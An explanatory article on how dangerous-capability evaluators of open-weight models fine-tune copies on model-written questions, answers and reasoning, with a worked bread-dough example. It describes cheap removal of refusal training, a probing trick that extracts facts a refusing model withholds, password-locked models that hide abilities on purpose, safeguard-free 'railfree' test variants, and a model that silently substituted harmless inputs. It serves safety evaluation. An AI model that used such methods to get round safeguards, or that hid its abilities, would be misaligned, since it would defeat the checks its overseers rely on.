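# Model-written questions, answers and reasoning as training data in tests of dangerous AI capability

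## Why evaluators train models on hazardous subjects

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot take the parameters back or control what people do with their copies. Some developers therefore try to find out before release how dangerous other people could make the model. They look mainly at biology, chemistry and computer hacking, where skilled help could contribute to mass casualties or large-scale damage. In the most demanding version of the test, evaluators train a copy of the model further to make it as capable as they can in one of these fields, then measure what it can do. This gives a worst-case estimate, meaning the most dangerous performance that a given kind of attacker could get from the model.

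The extra training needs examples, usually questions with good answers and often the reasoning that leads to them. Few people can write such examples, so evaluators have other models write them from existing documents. The reliability of the final score depends partly on the quality of these examples.

### What a refusal measures

Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, and makers of open-weight models have often reported how reliably their models refuse as a sign of safety. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, objected that such tests examine only the released version, which an attacker can change. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including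 by further training.

For years, people have been able to undo a model's safety training with little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the older results. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Another team needed roughly a hundred examples, and a third found that further training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals.

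Refusal training is easy to remove because it leaves the underlying abilities in the parameters. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, showed this with geography questions. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and both copies refused all 159 test questions. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers, asked the refusing copies whether each candidate was right, yes or no, and chose the one that got the strongest yes. When the candidates included the right answer, this method selected it 90.8% of the time with the refusing copies, compared with 96.2% with the original model.

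The trick would have gained an outsider little in this case. Across all 159 facts, the copies' choices were right 83.7% of the time, while the smaller model's own majority answer was right 85.2%. But the copies still had most of the facts they refused to state, and an evaluator who counted refusals would have scored their knowledge of geography at zero.

### Training and testing a copy

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. It has two main forms. In fine-tuning by imitation (also "supervised fine-tuning"), the evaluator supplies questions with good answers, and the training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to produce those answers, word by word. In fine-tuning by reward ("reinforcement learning"), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.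 Unlike imitation, this doesn't require anyone to write good answers, only a way to recognise them, but the model must sometimes produce a good answer by itself because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

Researchers use "teacher" for a model that writes training examples and "student" for the model they train on those examples and then test. Examples written by a teacher rather than a person are generated data.

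Many evaluations begin with a helpful-only model, a version the developer keeps for testing that answers requests the public version would refuse. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests. Testing a helpful-only model shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators fine-tune it further on a particular field to find out whether it could do more there with training.

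Tests of dangerous capabilities are usually indirect, since nobody can responsibly have a model help with an actual attack to see if it works. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of the risk, constructs a "proxy task" that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, gets the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates to the risk. A proxy test is a harmless test whose score stands in for an ability that evaluators cannot safely test directly. In a typical one, the model has to find a deliberate mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol.

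The last step, extrapolating from a score on a proxy test to an outcome in a laboratory, is weak regardless of how the model got the score. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which people without laboratory training attempted virology-related procedures, some of them with help from mid-2025 models. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, although models of that period scored well on written biology tests. However, so many participants in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could have missed a real effect, and there were hints that the models helped with individual steps.

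### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Fine-tuning can raise a score by bringing out an ability the model already has, which evaluators call elicitation, or by teaching the model something new. Suppose a model was trained on many texts about clockwork but answers questions on clock repair in one vague line. A dozen examples of full diagnoses may be enough to make it work through a fault properly, because they only have to show what sort of answer to give. Now suppose the model has to give the length of the pendulum in a particular church tower, a figure that appeared nowhere in its training. Examples about other clocks will not help, so somebody has to put the figure into the training set.

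In the best-known experiment on elicitation, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested when fine-tuning recovers an ability that a model does not show (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, May 2024). Natural cases are hard to study because nobody knows what the model can do until elicitation succeeds, so they hid abilities on purpose. They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The model's performance with the password gave them a known ceiling, and they measured how close fine-tuning brought it to that ceiling without the password.

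They did this for four main tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), competition mathematics (12,500), explaining what is wrong with faulty code (3,726), and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test spanning many academic subjects (15,439). They used separate portions of each set to lock the model, unlock it and run the final test. The locked models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by present standards. In coding and mathematics, the demonstrations used for unlocking came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so a teacher model was already writing examples for a student model.

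On tasks that call for a long written answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. On code critiques, the model improved quickly but stopped short of its ceiling, probably because it could not imitate the reference critiques well.

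Demonstrations from just one branch of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others, and demonstrations from one group of MMLU subjects usually unlocked performance in the rest, though less evenly.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the answer wrong, the student model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its own best performance, and adding demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues applied this finding to a real evaluation, in which Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score after such training is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the older model's demonstrations may have limited the newer model's performance.

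Fine-tuning by reward worked without any good demonstrations, provided the model's starting answers were not too poor. In one method, the locked model, which had learned to imitate a weaker model, wrote many answers. The researchers trained it on the best tenth and repeated the cycle. This recovered most of the lost performance on code and critiques. It did worse on mathematics because the weaker model almost never solved a problem, so few of the locked model's answers were worth rewarding.

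Real cases are probably harder. The locked models had been explicitly trained on the answers that the experimenters later recovered, so those answers were easy to elicit. In a small test with artificial number puzzles, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Roger and Greenblatt took the work as evidence that elicitation is relatively easy as long as the good answer is salient to the model, and they expected some hidden abilities to be less salient than the ones they tested.

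More recent work that hid a skill in a different way supports the same conclusion. Proud and Fram made narrow edits to a single layer of Qwen3-8B to produce five models that lost much of their skill in Perl, a programming language, but kept their skill in Python and Bash. All five regained at least half of the lost performance from eight examples.

A small set of generated data can be enough for evaluators to bring out an ability the model already has, but it may not be enough if the model lacks the relevant facts. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that protections added after training often take little computing to undo, whereas restoring what a developer kept out of the original training data often takes considerably more.

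More computing need not cost much money, however. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld viral proteins from the training of models specialised for protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting properties of those proteins. Fine-tuning on viral protein data restored the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 even for the largest model. These were small models with a narrow purpose, and the result may not carry over to general ones. But it suggests that getting data that contains the missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle than the training itself. A teacher model can supply a missing fact only if it has learned that fact or is working from a document that contains it.

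### Standing in for the attacker

When evaluators train a model on a hazardous subject, they stand in for an attacker who might do the same. If the model still scores badly, that result is an upper limit on the risk only if the evaluators are at least as capable as the attacker, a condition that Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, considers essential. Judging the test therefore means comparing the labour and skill of the two groups. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors in the place of lone terrorists. The team is probably larger than all the lone terrorists put together, and each member is probably more skilled, so whatever the team fails to get out of the model, the terrorists would most likely fail to get as well.

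The evaluators' score is a valid upper limit on what an attacker could reach only if the evaluators have data and equipment at least as good as the attacker's. Otherwise, the attacker might beat it. When the evaluators are far better equipped, the limit is still valid but may be well above anything the attacker could reach.

The comparison gets harder over time because methods of training and using models improve. Clymer doubts that a developer could ever field a team that matches the whole machine-learning research community. *The Elicitation Game*, a follow-up to the password-locked experiment, notes that people have sometimes brought out unsuspected abilities in a model long after its release. Clymer proposes repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This makes sense for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can restrict access after a bad result.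 The developer of an open-weight model can repeat the test but cannot recall the copies, so the evaluation before release has to leave a margin for methods that do not exist yet. Clymer also points out that a team of evaluators can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so the comparison between those two stays fair for longer.

### Who writes the examples

The upper limit fails if the evaluators' training data is thinner than what an attacker could assemble, so the shortage of experts matters. BioTIER (Marshall et al.) is a set of 542 prompts that tests which biology questions a model refuses. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus to be included, and the team then wrote more to fill gaps in coverage. This work produced only questions, without the answers and reasoning that a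 training set requires. The password-locked models needed roughly a few hundred examples for multiple choice, where they already had the knowledge. Teaching a model a field it does not know takes many more, because the examples have to cover the field's facts.

Clymer also argues that human demonstrations are expensive, and that imitating even an excellent expert may hold a model back because it might do better with strategies that no person would use.

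Even a capable public model is a poor source of training data on hazardous subjects, most obviously because it refuses many of the questions. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the BioTIER prompts by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the high-risk prompts, as it was designed to. It also answered only 37.3% of the benign and borderline prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% a week later, after an apparent change to its safeguards. Training data from such a model would have its largest gaps in the hazardous material that evaluators most need, and the gaps could change from week to week.

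The refusals can extend well into routine work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post by a working researcher, tested several models with an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples. Opus 5.5 declined on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and a molecular biologist graded the best of their reports at 85%.

Partial answers do more harm to a training set than open refusals, because a filter can remove refusals, while hedged or incomplete answers look like ordinary ones. A student model trained on them learns to hedge and omit too, so its score falls for reasons unrelated to its capability. SecureBio found that an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, when asked for help with a hazardous task, sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and carried on. This has some merit as a safeguard, but it would introduce unmarked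 errors into a training set.

Evaluators therefore want both teacher models and models to test that have no safeguards, and developers give such versions to outsiders for testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, describes one case. SecureBio got access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It received several variants of the same underlying model. One ran without its biological classifiers, which are filters outside the model that block dangerous exchanges. Another, which OpenAI has not released, was "railfree", meaning it had neither the classifiers nor any biological safeguards in the model itself. Others had all the protections of the public product.

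On a test of whether an AI agent can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the fully protected variants refused every request. The first variant without classifiers refused 2.1% of requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The railfree variant refused none and scored 69.8%. Only the variants that attempted the task could show how well the model performs. On a separate test of practical virology knowledge, the first variant without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from that score, so it measures what the model knows, not how much help a member of the public would get from it.

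The practice extends beyond biology. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI ran the models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, against a simulated company network. It warns that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. OpenAI has not released the weights of either model, so outsiders can work with an unprotected version only by arrangement with the company or by getting around the safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections and train it further.

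## How documents become questions and answers, and what this adds

A teacher model without safeguards will write as many training examples as evaluators want, but if its knowledge of a subject is poor, the examples will have gaps and mistakes. Evaluators therefore give it source documents from which to write questions, answers or reasoning. The process is the same for any subject, so a page about bread dough can illustrate it.

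### One page about bread dough

Suppose the source document is a page from a baking manual that contains eight facts:

1. Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide.
2. Kneading links proteins from the flour into a stretchy network called gluten.
3. The gluten traps the gas, so the dough rises.
4. Dough rises faster in a warm kitchen than in a cold one.
5. Salt slows the yeast.
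6. A night in the refrigerator slows the rise and improves the flavour.
7. The dough is ready to shape when it has roughly doubled in size.
8. The heat of the oven kills the yeast.

The evaluators first split the manual into short passages, because a teacher given a whole chapter may skip details. But short passages separate related facts, and a cut in the wrong place separates a statement from the words that explain it. For example, if one passage ends with the overnight rise and the next begins "This also improves the flavour", the second passage doesn't show what "this" refers to.

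Next, the teacher chooses the facts to ask about. It may well pick the main point, that yeast makes gas, and skip the remark about salt. It may also pick something useless, such as the recipe number. A fact left out at this step will be missing from the training set no matter how many questions the teacher writes.

The questions have to stand alone, because the student will not have the page when it takes the test. "What does the author advise for cold kitchens?" makes no sense without the manual, but "Why does bread dough rise more slowly in a cold kitchen?" can be understood on its own. *EVE* (2026), which describes a language model for Earth observation, includes a separate step in which a model rewrites questions tied to a passage so that they can be answered without it. A rewritten question can still depend on the passage without appearing to. "How long does dough take to rise?" reads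 like a complete question, but it has no general answer, and the page gave a time only for one recipe in one kitchen.

Some facts are incomplete without their source, such as the plot of a story or the accounts of a company. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials, leaving out details such as the title or the company's name lowered the student's accuracy, presumably because the student could not tell which document a fact belonged to.

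The teacher also writes the answers, and the page should support them. The page says that the oven's heat kills the yeast, but the teacher may add the temperature at which this happens. That figure may be right, but it came from the teacher's memory, so the page can't be used to confirm it. Some answers will be wrong, and checking will miss some of those.

The teacher then varies the form. The fact about salt can become a direct question ("What does salt do to yeast?"), a reversed question ("Which common ingredient slows yeast down?") or a small problem ("A baker forgot the salt, and the dough rose sooner than usual. Why?"). Each rewording can change the meaning, for instance by turning "slows" into "stops". Without guidance, a teacher also tends to reuse a few phrasings.

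Finally, the evaluators remove duplicates. A program that looks for identical text will miss the overlap between "What gas makes bread rise?" and "Which gas does yeast give off in dough?" A program that compares meanings may treat "What does salt do to yeast?" and "What does warmth do to yeast?" as duplicates, although they test different facts. Removing rewordings can also weaken the method, which works partly because it presents the same fact in several wordings.

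### Why a single reading teaches little

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training once on "Salt slows the yeast" makes the model slightly more likely to continue "Salt slows the" with "yeast". It helps much less when someone asks why unsalted dough is rising so fast, because that question uses different words and starts from the effect rather than the cause.

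*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) collects earlier evidence that this is a general weakness. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" struggle to learn that B is A, a problem called the reversal curse. A model must be trained on a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it reliably. People need far less text. A 13-year-old has taken in fewer than 100 million tokens, while leading open models of 2024 had trained on about 15 trillion.

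The internet covers well-known subjects in many forms. Yang and colleagues point out that linear algebra appears in textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and computer code. A new branch of mathematics may exist only in a few textbooks, and a model trained on those alone will learn little.

Rewording helps with this, but it doesn't add links between facts that the original leaves unstated. The page on dough states that salt slows yeast, that yeast makes gas and that trapped gas makes the dough rise, but not that very salty dough rises slowly. A person works this out while reading, whereas a model may learn each statement and still miss what follows from them together. If the teacher writes out the conclusion, the student can learn it directly. There are also many possible links to write about, since eight facts form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, though many of these won't lead to an interesting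 conclusion.

### The EntiGraph experiment

Yang and colleagues built a method called EntiGraph around these links and tested it on 265 articles and short books, ranging from science fiction to journalism. The texts totaled 1.3 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the smallest collection that recent projects had used to further train a model on a whole field.

The texts came from QuALITY, an existing reading test with 4,609 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The researchers added the title and author to every question so that it made sense without the text. They also checked that the material was obscure. GPT-4, the teacher in this experiment, answered 51.30% of the questions correctly without the text and 86.09% with it, so it had not already learned the texts.

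In EntiGraph, the teacher first lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a text. Then it takes them two or three at a time, retells the text with emphasis on each, and discusses how they are connected. For the dough page, it might write about how salt and the refrigerator both slow the rise. A text with 50 such items has 1,225 pairs, so the variety comes from the combinations rather than from the teacher thinking of new things to say. The output is prose without questions, and the student trains on it the same way it did on its original training text.

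The teacher generated 455 million tokens from the original 1.3 million, or 350 for each source token. The student was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Its accuracy without access to the texts rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Training on the original texts alone made the student slightly worse than it had been with no extra training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the texts were a narrow sample of English, which may have damaged the student's general ability, and that they stated each fact in too few ways. Training on simple rephrasings of the texts worked better, but the results improved slowly as the volume grew. The researchers stopped adding rephrasings at 38 million tokens, when the results were clearly behind EntiGraph's.

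They also tried having the teacher write questions and answers directly. Accuracy rose steeply, to about the level EntiGraph reached with far more text. But the teacher had to read a long article each time to produce a few short questions, which made this method much more expensive overall than EntiGraph. Generating 28 million tokens of questions and answers cost more than $5,000 at September 2024 prices.

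The difference also showed in summaries. One of the texts, "Beach Scene", is a short story about a small animal called Purnie who can stop time. Asked to summarise it from memory, a model trained on the original texts described a painting of people at the seaside. The EntiGraph model gave the main points of the plot, though it called Purnie a boy.

GPT-4 is a strong teacher, so some of the student's improvement may come from what GPT-4 already knew rather than from the texts. This cannot explain all of it, because the student's final score was higher than GPT-4's score from memory. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis (Yang, 2026), reports a more direct check in which the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B, a model about as capable as the student. The student's accuracy was lower than with GPT-4 as the teacher at every volume of training data, but it rose at the same rate, and at 334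 million tokens it had also passed GPT-4's score from memory.

The thesis also repeats the experiment on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, with exam questions as the test. Accuracy rose from 48.26% to 53.87%, a smaller gain than in the original experiment, on material closer to what evaluators care about.

How much the training adds also depends on the alternative. Someone who has the documents can use retrieval, which lets the model search them and read the relevant passages before it answers. Llama 3 8B without the extra training scored 60.35% with retrieval, a gain of 20.86 percentage points. EntiGraph training gained 16.73 points without access to the documents during the test, which is 80% as much. The two together reached 62.60%, only about two points above retrieval alone. In this experiment, most of what the student had learned was also available to anyone with the same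 texts and a search tool.

### What a doubling buys

Accuracy in the EntiGraph experiment grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of generated text. This means that each doubling of the text adds about the same number of points:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(N)

Here N is the number of generated tokens in millions, a is the accuracy at one million tokens, and b is the gain from a doubling. The curve Yang and colleagues fitted to their results rises from about 43.3% at 1.3 million tokens to 56.2% at 455 million. That is 12.9 points over 8.45 doublings, so b is about 1.5 points and a is about 42.7%.

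The first of these doublings takes 1.3 million extra tokens and the last takes 227 million, for the same average gain. The formula is an approximation, and the gain from one doubling varies between about 0.7 and 2.4 points along the fitted curve. The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, since the fitted curve levels off at about 64.5% accuracy.

Yang and colleagues explain the shape with a simple mathematical model. Imagine every item in the documents as a point, and draw an arrow between two points when the documents state how they are related. A student that trains on the documents memorises these arrows and nothing else. The teacher then repeatedly picks two points at random. If a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second, it writes out the chain, and the student learns a direct arrow from the first point to every other point on it. If there is no chain, nothing happens. After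 t rounds, the share of all possible arrows that the student knows is roughly

p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − rₖ)ᵗ]

where p is the share stated in the documents and C governs how much the teacher can add, which depends on how many pairs have a chain between them. Pairs differ in how often they turn up on a chain. For pairs of type k, rₖ is the chance that a single round supplies the missing arrow, μ(k) is the proportion of pairs of that type, and the sum runs over all types.

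The teacher soon connects pairs that lie on many chains but takes much longer to reach remote ones. Growth is therefore fast at first, then slows, and stops when the teacher has written out everything that follows from the documents. In the dough example, a chain through yeast and gas links salt to rising. Nothing on the page links salt to the price of flour, so more rounds will not connect them.

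The model is crude because it ignores that a real student forgets things and sometimes draws conclusions by itself. Still, it gives evaluators a practical test. If accuracy is still rising at the largest volume of data they tried, they have not yet found the most a student could learn from the documents. A worst-case estimate should report scores at several volumes, since a single score does not show whether accuracy has levelled off.

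### Active Reading and later methods

EntiGraph rewrites every document in the same way, whereas Active Reading, introduced in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), adapts the rewriting to each document. The teacher first lists ways to study the document, such as a timeline for a history page or an analogy for a difficult idea, and then writes each one. For the dough page, it might list a table of everything that speeds up or slows down the rise.

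Lin and colleagues compared this with older methods on two tests. One has 3,449 obscure questions with answers on Wikipedia. The other, FinanceBench, has questions about companies' financial reports, and the column below covers those that mainly require finding a stated fact. The student model was Llama 3.1 8B, and each rewriting method produced about four billion words.

| What the student trained on | Wikipedia questions, % correct | FinanceBench fact questions, % correct |
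|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and short answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, with the type of test known | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| No extra training, but the right document at hand | 65.9 | 84.7 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained student model did about as well from memory as the untrained one did when given the right page. A large gap remained on FinanceBench, where Active Reading scored 26.8%, compared with 44.4% when the document was provided. These scores include questions that need calculation or other reasoning.

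These models had an easy task in one respect, because their training covered only the pages that held the answers. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other Wikipedia pages, recall of the original facts dropped sharply. They recovered it by changing how they trained the model and mixing in a large share of ordinary text, though they could not fully explain why this helped.

They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, six million articles, and generated a trillion tokens. The model's score on SimpleQA, the larger test from which they had taken the Wikipedia questions, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. That is close to the score of DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, but far below the 66% reached by training on only the relevant pages. An evaluator who selects documents to match a test may therefore get a much higher score than one who trains the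 same model on a whole field.

In that comparison, models learned less from questions and answers than from Active Reading. Han and colleagues found the reverse when they returned to the QuALITY texts with a small teacher model. They think the difference comes from how the answers were written. Their answers included a short explanation, while those of Lin and colleagues were as brief as possible. When Han and colleagues removed the explanations from their own data, accuracy was poor.

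Han and colleagues found that all the existing methods they tried, including EntiGraph and Active Reading, stopped improving before matching retrieval, even with a teacher much larger than the student. When they combined questions with rewritten documents, accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, reaching 67.0% at 700 million tokens, compared with 65.3% for retrieval. Telling the teacher to write each document with a particular question in mind made the documents more varied and raised accuracy to 68.2%.

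Across two student models and three tests, this improved method beat retrieval in five of the six combinations. Trained students that also used retrieval scored 1.4 to 10.3 points higher than retrieval alone, so training can add more to a set of documents than the two points it added in the EntiGraph experiment. The largest gains were on questions about long medical records.

One of their experiments helps separate eliciting an ability from teaching one. They mixed rewritten versions of the QuALITY stories with questions about the medical records, which are unrelated to the stories. The student did better on the stories than it had with the rewritten stories alone, so the medical questions seem to have taught it how to recall what it had read. Questions about the stories worked better still, so they also taught it facts. If a model's evaluation score rises after training on generated questions,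 part of the rise probably comes from practice in recall.

Larger student models appear to need less generated text. Han and colleagues estimated that a model with 14 billion parameters would match retrieval once the generated text was 102 times as long as the source, while one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times. They extrapolated these figures beyond the volumes of text they had tested, and their largest model is small by present standards. Still, the trend suggests that a large open-weight model would not necessarily need the 350 to 1 ratio of generated to source text in the EntiGraph experiment.

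### Volume and coverage

All these results concern how well a student learns what the documents contain. A large training set can still miss much of it. Coverage measures this, as the share of facts in the source that at least one question tests:

coverage = source facts tested by at least one question ÷ all source facts

Suppose the teacher writes 200 questions about the dough page: 120 on yeast and gas, 50 on kneading and gluten, and 30 on warm and cold kitchens. These questions test only the first four of the page's eight facts, so coverage is 50%. Another 200 questions on the same four facts would double the volume but leave coverage at 50%. Adding four questions, one each on salt, the refrigerator, the doubling in size and the oven, would raise coverage to 100%.

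To measure coverage, an evaluator needs a list of the facts and checks whether at least one question depends on each. Someone other than the teacher should make the list, because a teacher that left the salt out of its questions may also leave it out of the list, and coverage would then look complete. For a large collection, the evaluator can use a random sample of passages.

To measure coverage, Lin and colleagues had a larger model judge whether the generated text contained the answers to 100 of their Wikipedia questions. After 75 passages per document, the text from every method contained the answers to most of them. The generated questions and answers had the highest coverage, yet the student learned less from them than from Active Reading. Lin and colleagues think variety made the difference, since the generated questions and the paraphrases were much more repetitive than the Active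 Reading text. High coverage is therefore necessary for teaching a field but not sufficient. A useful report would give both the coverage and the number of distinct wordings for each fact.

Judging training data by a test shows only whether the data prepared the student model for that test's questions, and a teacher model with access to the questions can write data aimed at them. *SPA* (2026), a simple method for expanding a small collection of documents, doesn't use the test questions. A high score after training on this kind of data is better evidence that the student has learned the subject.

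Even questions and answers that cover everything in the documents will miss what the documents omit. The dough page, for example, does not describe how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. If the teacher model was trained on other bakers' writing about this, it can add a description, but that description can't be checked against the page. If the information is in neither the page nor the teacher, asking more questions will not produce it. Rewriting can at best bring out what already follows from the two together.

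A low score after training may mean that the student failed to learn the material, or that the training data never contained the information needed for the test. To tell these apart, evaluators can rerun the test on the untrained model with the source documents provided. If it still fails on questions of plain fact, the documents probably lack the answers, and the low score is weak evidence about what the model could do after training on better documents.

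## Adding worked reasoning to the answers

A student model that knows every fact on the dough page may still be unable to work out why a particular loaf failed, because the cause depends on several facts together and on what the baker did. Evaluators therefore often have the teacher model write worked reasoning, the steps that lead from a question to its answer, and train the student on both the steps and the answer.

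### A loaf that failed to rise

Suppose a baker kneads a dough well, adds the usual amount of salt, leaves it in a cold kitchen for an hour and bakes it. The loaf comes out dense. A bare answer to "What went wrong?" would be "The kitchen was cold, so the dough needed longer to rise." With worked reasoning, the training example might read:

> A loaf is dense when the dough holds too little gas, either because the yeast made too little or because the gas escaped. The baker kneaded the dough well, so the gluten should have held the gas, and the yeast probably made too little. Salt and cold both slow yeast. The salt was normal but the kitchen was cold, so after an hour the dough had probably not doubled in size. The oven then killed the yeast. The baker should have waited until the dough had doubled.

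A student model trained on answers alone can get them right by learning that dense loaves come from cold kitchens. It will then blame the cold for a loaf that rose in a warm room but had three times the usual salt. Answers with worked reasoning show how to rule out causes, which also works for the salty loaf. Planning needs the same skill, since someone who wants fresh bread at seven has to work back from the baking to the rise and the kneading.

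Reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, as in a question such as "What does salt do to yeast?" that needs no chain of steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning first. One of their two tests had 1,000 factual questions, about 90% of which needed only a single fact. All three models were more likely to find the right answer within a given number of attempts when they reasoned. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. A larger part came from recalling related facts on the way to the answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also reports that models did 6.9% worse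 on average at recalling facts when forced to skip their reasoning. Training on bare answers could therefore lower a student's score even on plain recall, if it teaches the student to answer without reasoning.

### Keeping the attempts that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, showed that a model can write the reasoning itself, as long as somebody already has the final answers. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is a loop:

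1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it reason through a large set of questions.
2. Keep only the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on those attempts.
4. Repeat with the improved model until it stops getting better.

The loop stalls when the model cannot solve any new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint for each question it had failed, and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They left the hint out of the training example, so the example read as if the model had found the answer unaided.

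GPT-J, a small model even for its time, scored 36.6% on multiple-choice questions about everyday life when it had only seen the worked examples, and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. Training on its own successful reasoning raised this to 68.8%, and adding the hints raised it to 72.5%. GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large, scored 73.0% after training on answers alone. GPT-J wrote the reasoning itself, so the reasoning contained no facts from outside the model beyond the answers, which both versions had. The 12.5-point gain over training on answers alone therefore looks like elicitation.

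In STaR, the teacher and the student are the same model. Many later projects have a stronger teacher attempt each question several times, then train a different student on the attempts that pass. For the dense loaf, a teacher might write five diagnoses. If two give the cold kitchen as the cause, two the flour and one the salt, the evaluators keep the two that match the known cause.

### Imitation compared with reward

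Training by imitation makes the teacher's solution more likely by reducing this quantity:

loss = − Σ log P(next token of the solution, given the question and the solution so far)

In training by reward, a checker scores the student's own attempts, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A common version compares each attempt with the student's other attempts at the same question:

weight = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

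Suppose the student diagnoses the loaf eight times and gets it right twice. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the student learns nothing from the question.

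Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates training by reward, because discarding a wrong attempt amounts to giving it a score of zero. The two methods differ more when a separate teacher writes the attempts, because the student then trains on another model's reasoning instead of its own.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same physics problems. Models wrote most of the problems, and each answer was a short program, which a checker ran and compared with a reference. The student was a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For imitation, it trained on correct solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were right after training on the easy generated problems.

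| Test problems | No extra training | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, easy | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Generated, medium | 26.7 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| Adapted from textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Adapted from research papers | 19.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| TPBench, a separate physics test | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |

Training by imitation did better than training by reward on problems like those in the training set, but worse on the rest. With imitation, the gain on problems from research papers was within the margin of error. An evaluator who tested only on generated problems would have picked imitation, which carried over less well to other problems.

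This ranking comes from one small student model and may not hold elsewhere. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) argues, based on competition mathematics, that imitating a strong teacher can beat reward training applied directly to a model without earlier fine-tuning. For a worst-case estimate, it makes sense to try both and report the higher score.

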